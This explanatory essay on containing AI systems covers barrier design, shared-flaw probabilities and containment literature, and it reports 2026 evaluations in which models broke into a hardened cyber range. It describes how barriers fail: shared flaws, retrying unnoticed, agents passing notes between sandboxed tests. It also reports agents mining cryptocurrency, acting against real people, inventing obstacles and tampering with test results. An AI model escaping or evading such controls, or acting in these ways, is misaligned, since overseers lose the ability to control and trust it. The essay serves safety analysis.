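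Developers can remove one common motive for escape, without solving the whole problem of character, by counting a report of an obstacle as finishing the task, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. They have to set the reward for such a report carefully, for the same reason that Soares and colleagues had to balance the value of a shutdown. The agent will keep looking for a way around the obstacle if the reward is too low, and will gain by giving up early or inventing obstacles if it is too high.

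## What use is a barrier that a stronger system might defeat?

Developers can't yet rely on training to remove a system's reasons to leave, so they also need barriers. Even if a strong enough system will get through any barrier, as critics argue, a barrier may contain the systems that exist now, or hold a stronger one long enough for people to notice what it is doing.

### Clever prisoners and simple walls

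Prisons are the usual example of how people can confine someone more intelligent than themselves. Some inmates are more intelligent than their guards, and inmates often outnumber guards, yet most never escape, partly because walls work regardless of how intelligent the inmates are. The barriers around an AI don't have to rely on human guards either. Yudkowsky won his boxing games by persuading a person, but persuasion can't make a disconnected cable carry a signal.

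One objection is that modern prisons benefit from centuries of experience with escapes, whereas the first barrier around a superhuman AI will be more like the first prison. Developers can draw on decades of experience with computer security. But a prison wall only has to stop people, whose strength and skills are familiar, while nobody knows in advance what a new AI system will be able to do.

AI systems also have advantages that prisoners lack. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if the copies can communicate, they can all use a gap that one of them finds. They can work faster than human guards. An inmate who fails to escape loses privileges and is watched more closely, but an agent may lose nothing when a command fails, and its operators may restart it many times. An escaped program might also copy itself to other computers.

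But the guards can know far more about an AI system than a prison governor knows about an inmate. They can record every command, pause the system, and rerun the same hour with one detail changed. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists what a container for a human-level AI would need to make this possible. The system must not be able to alter its logs or store anything that survives from one test to the next, and separate tests must not be able to exchange messages. *Tripwires*, automatic checks that shut the system down if it seems to be misbehaving, must be out of its reach and mostly hidden from it. Babcock and his colleagues knew of no software that met all these requirements. A decade later, OpenAI's sandboxes still failed to stop agents in separate tests from leaving each other notes.

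It is less certain that machines can do the guarding. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He was warning about cyberattacks in general. People who run a sandbox should have an easier time than a hospital or a bank, because a guard program that shuts down a test by mistake does little harm.

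### Does each new constraint help?

Critics often argue by counterexample. Designers propose a constraint, a critic describes a way round it, the designers add another constraint, and eventually everyone gives up. Each counterexample shows that a gap remains, but not that the new gap is as easy to use as the old one. The conclusion that constraints are hopeless only follows if the chance of disaster stays high however many the designers add. If that chance falls from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the designers are making progress, much as programmers do when they fix bugs.

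The critics' assumption is doubtful because every system, however capable, will find some tasks too hard, and constraints can make escape harder. Let $X$ be the level of capability a system needs to do catastrophic harm without constraints, and $Y$ the level it needs with them. If designers can raise $Y$ far above $X$, the first systems to pass $X$ will probably still be below $Y$, unless capability jumps very suddenly.

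One constraint can also prevent dangerous behavior that another would allow. Capping a paperclip-making machine's goal at a million paperclips removes most of its reason to seize the world's steel, though it might still hide so that nobody interrupts it. A one-year deadline leaves it no time to hide for decades and build up its strength. It might instead release something destructive that keeps working after the deadline, but not if its goal also rules out causing any deaths.

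Constraints can therefore be worth adding even if none of them is perfect. The paperclip example is weaker than the general point because it relies on rules written into a goal, and nobody knows how to give a neural network exactly the goal they have written down. A deadline also depends on a clock that the system might be able to change. A new constraint doesn't always make the next plan much harder, as the factory's owners found when they widened their ban on certain draws of water. Blocking a whole class of plans, such as all those that need the internet, is more effective than banning one plan at a time.

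Even a good constraint only raises $Y$, the level of capability a system needs to defeat it. If developers keep building more capable systems without improving the constraints at the same rate, one of those systems will eventually exceed $Y$.

### Somewhere to run the tests

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, who are among the people who have worked on containment in most detail, write in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that "containment is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want to use it to develop systems with more robust properties, such as corrigibility. A system that was corrigible and had learned what people value wouldn't need containment. But developers are unlikely to build one correctly at the first attempt, so they need containment while they find their mistakes.

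Testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable AI that learns to play *Super Mario* for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The AI might do the same to set its score to the maximum, then exploit a flaw in the program that runs the game to raise its score again. By the time it reached the underlying computer, it would have broken out twice and received an enormous reward each time.

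AISI faced this problem in practice in 2026, when agents in its hacking exercises acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered test design. The institute was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, points out that the Chernobyl disaster also happened during a simulated accident.

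Turchin collects more than 50 containment measures and concludes that together they have a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI, but may not hold a superintelligent one. Turchin suggests that a system with the combined ability of about ten people might be both useful and safe to confine, while one with the ability of a thousand would break most defences. These numbers are guesses, and Turchin calls the first an "intuitive bet", but they explain why the container's main job in the design is to keep the system from becoming too strong to hold by improving itself.

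### Three barriers and one flaw

If any single barrier might fail, the obvious response is to use several. Suppose a system has to get through three barriers, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose there is also a one in twenty chance of a flaw that defeats all three at once, such as an administrator's password that unlocks every layer. The chance of escape becomes

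$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5%. Adding more barriers with the same flaw hardly helps.

| Barriers, each failing one time in ten | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 10% |
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Ten | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Halving the chance of the shared flaw does far more good here than adding seven barriers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about methods for training AI to behave well. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same conditions. The paper compares seven methods and tentatively concludes that they share many failure conditions. A less reliable method that fails in different conditions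 can therefore be worth more than a better one that fails when the others do. Barriers may be valuable for this reason, because a blocked network connection doesn't depend on whether training worked.

Turchin calculates that even 30 very weak measures, each of which fails 90% of the time, would all fail together only about 4% of the time. This result depends heavily on the measures failing independently, which is hard to believe when one very capable system is attacking all of them. The skill that defeats one measure will probably help with the next. If there is a 20% chance that the system can defeat everything its designers thought of, the chance of escape is at least 20%, however many measures they use.

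The one-in-a-thousand figure for three barriers also depends on the system getting only one try at each. If it can keep trying unnoticed, it will eventually get through all three. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the run. The chance of passing one barrier before the alarm goes off is $0.1/(0.1+0.3)$, or 25%, and the chance of passing all three is about 1.6%. If every failed try sets off the alarm, the chance of passing all three falls back to one in a thousand. Babcock and colleagues therefore want layers combined with intrusion detection, preferably in the outer layers, where a system that has broken only the inner ones can't switch it off.

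Even with strong barriers, an escape can become likely over many runs. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand and $n$ is 10,000, that chance is 99.995%. To keep it to 1% over the same number of runs, $p$ would have to be about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the system tries to escape in every run. If it tries in only one run in a hundred, there are about 100 attempts, and the chance of an escape falls to about 10%. Training that makes attempts rare, even if it doesn't eliminate them, therefore adds a great deal to the barriers' protection. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the whole risk comes from a single design flaw, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the flaw exists, the chance of any escape is still at most one in a thousand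 after 10,000 runs. But if the flaw does exist, the system may escape repeatedly.

Because risk builds up with use, Turchin advises using the most powerful systems rarely. People could ask such a system once for a simple program that searches for new drugs, then run that program as often as they like. This advice suits the question-answering machines Turchin had in mind better than the agents that companies now run by the thousand.

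### Every run on the hardest network

Designers can't treat a barrier's failure rate as fixed, because the next model may be much better at attacking the barrier. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its typical run took less than a day and cost less than $200.

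The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. The NCSC helped review its security, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier test on a small, weakly defended network, though AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, the best models could reliably defeat a hardened network.

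*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats that AISI attached to the result. The models ran with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

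The lack of defenders matters most for judging containment. Nobody was there to end a run, so a model could fail any number of times and keep trying, which makes Zero Energy resemble the case where three barriers eventually fall. The configuration error is a good example of a shared flaw because one mistake let the models bypass a layer that should have slowed them down. AISI also gave the models the goal of taking over the network, so the result is evidence of whether a system could get through a barrier, not whether it would try.

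Some targets still resisted attack when the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The tests didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, and at this rate of improvement, models may soon solve Elite challenges too.

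### The price of a strong barrier

The strongest barriers tend to make a system least useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure *light* if it burdens developers little, like an off switch within easy reach, and *medium* if it noticeably slows the system or the work. *Heavy* measures severely limit the system's uses. For example, an AI that can answer only a few multiple-choice questions can't write software.

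Disconnecting a computer from every outside network is expensive too, and it is less secure than it sounds, because developers who need a file may create a connection for convenience. The 2017 guidelines warn that a container may work until a researcher runs into a limitation and breaks an essential protection to get past it. Disconnection also doesn't stop a system from tampering with its own test results.

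Competition adds to the drawbacks of using a barrier. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever developers give up to make a system safe, and the more they have to give up, the more tempting it is to skip the safety measures. Turchin adds that a well-boxed AI can't stop a badly boxed one elsewhere, so careful confinement can give less careful projects an advantage.

A tight barrier can also give a system more reason to get past it, by making tasks impossible to finish. Designers can reduce this problem by supplying what the system needs inside the boundary. Turchin's list of measures includes a static, out-of-date copy of the internet, which would let a system look things up without being able to change anything outside. The copy wouldn't help with tasks that depend on today's news, but it could still be useful for the many tasks that don't.

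### Safety, delay and false confidence

A barrier gives the most safety when getting through it takes much more skill than the system has, and when a failed attempt ends the run. A narrow task also helps, because designers can block nearly everything and may be able to verify the gatekeeper mathematically. The barrier does not have to hold against every possible system, but people have to check it again whenever they put a more capable model behind it.

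A barrier may do no more than delay a stronger system. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly people notice the break-in and respond. If breaking in takes most of a day, a team that responds to alarms within an hour has time to stop it, but a team that reads the logs once a week will probably find out too late. OpenAI's agents had been communicating for weeks before the company shut its tests down in July 2026.

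A barrier can also give people information they weren't looking for. A firewall flagged traffic that led Alibaba's researchers to discover their agent was mining cryptocurrency. If the network had been open and unmonitored, they might never have known. Even a failed attempt is evidence of what the system is disposed to do, if someone records it and asks why it happened.

If nothing has escaped a barrier, the barrier may be strong, or nothing may have tried to escape. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about a system in real use should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. They imagine a robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then handles a real object dangerously, because the simulation idealised how the gripper bends. More simulated tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. Similarly, even a thousand runs of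 a weak model without an escape are very weak evidence that a sandbox would hold a strong one.

False confidence in a barrier is most dangerous when it changes what people do. A barrier that stops nine escapes in ten makes each run of the system ten times safer. But if the operators then feel safe enough to run the system twenty times as often, they should expect twice as many escapes as they would have had without the barrier.
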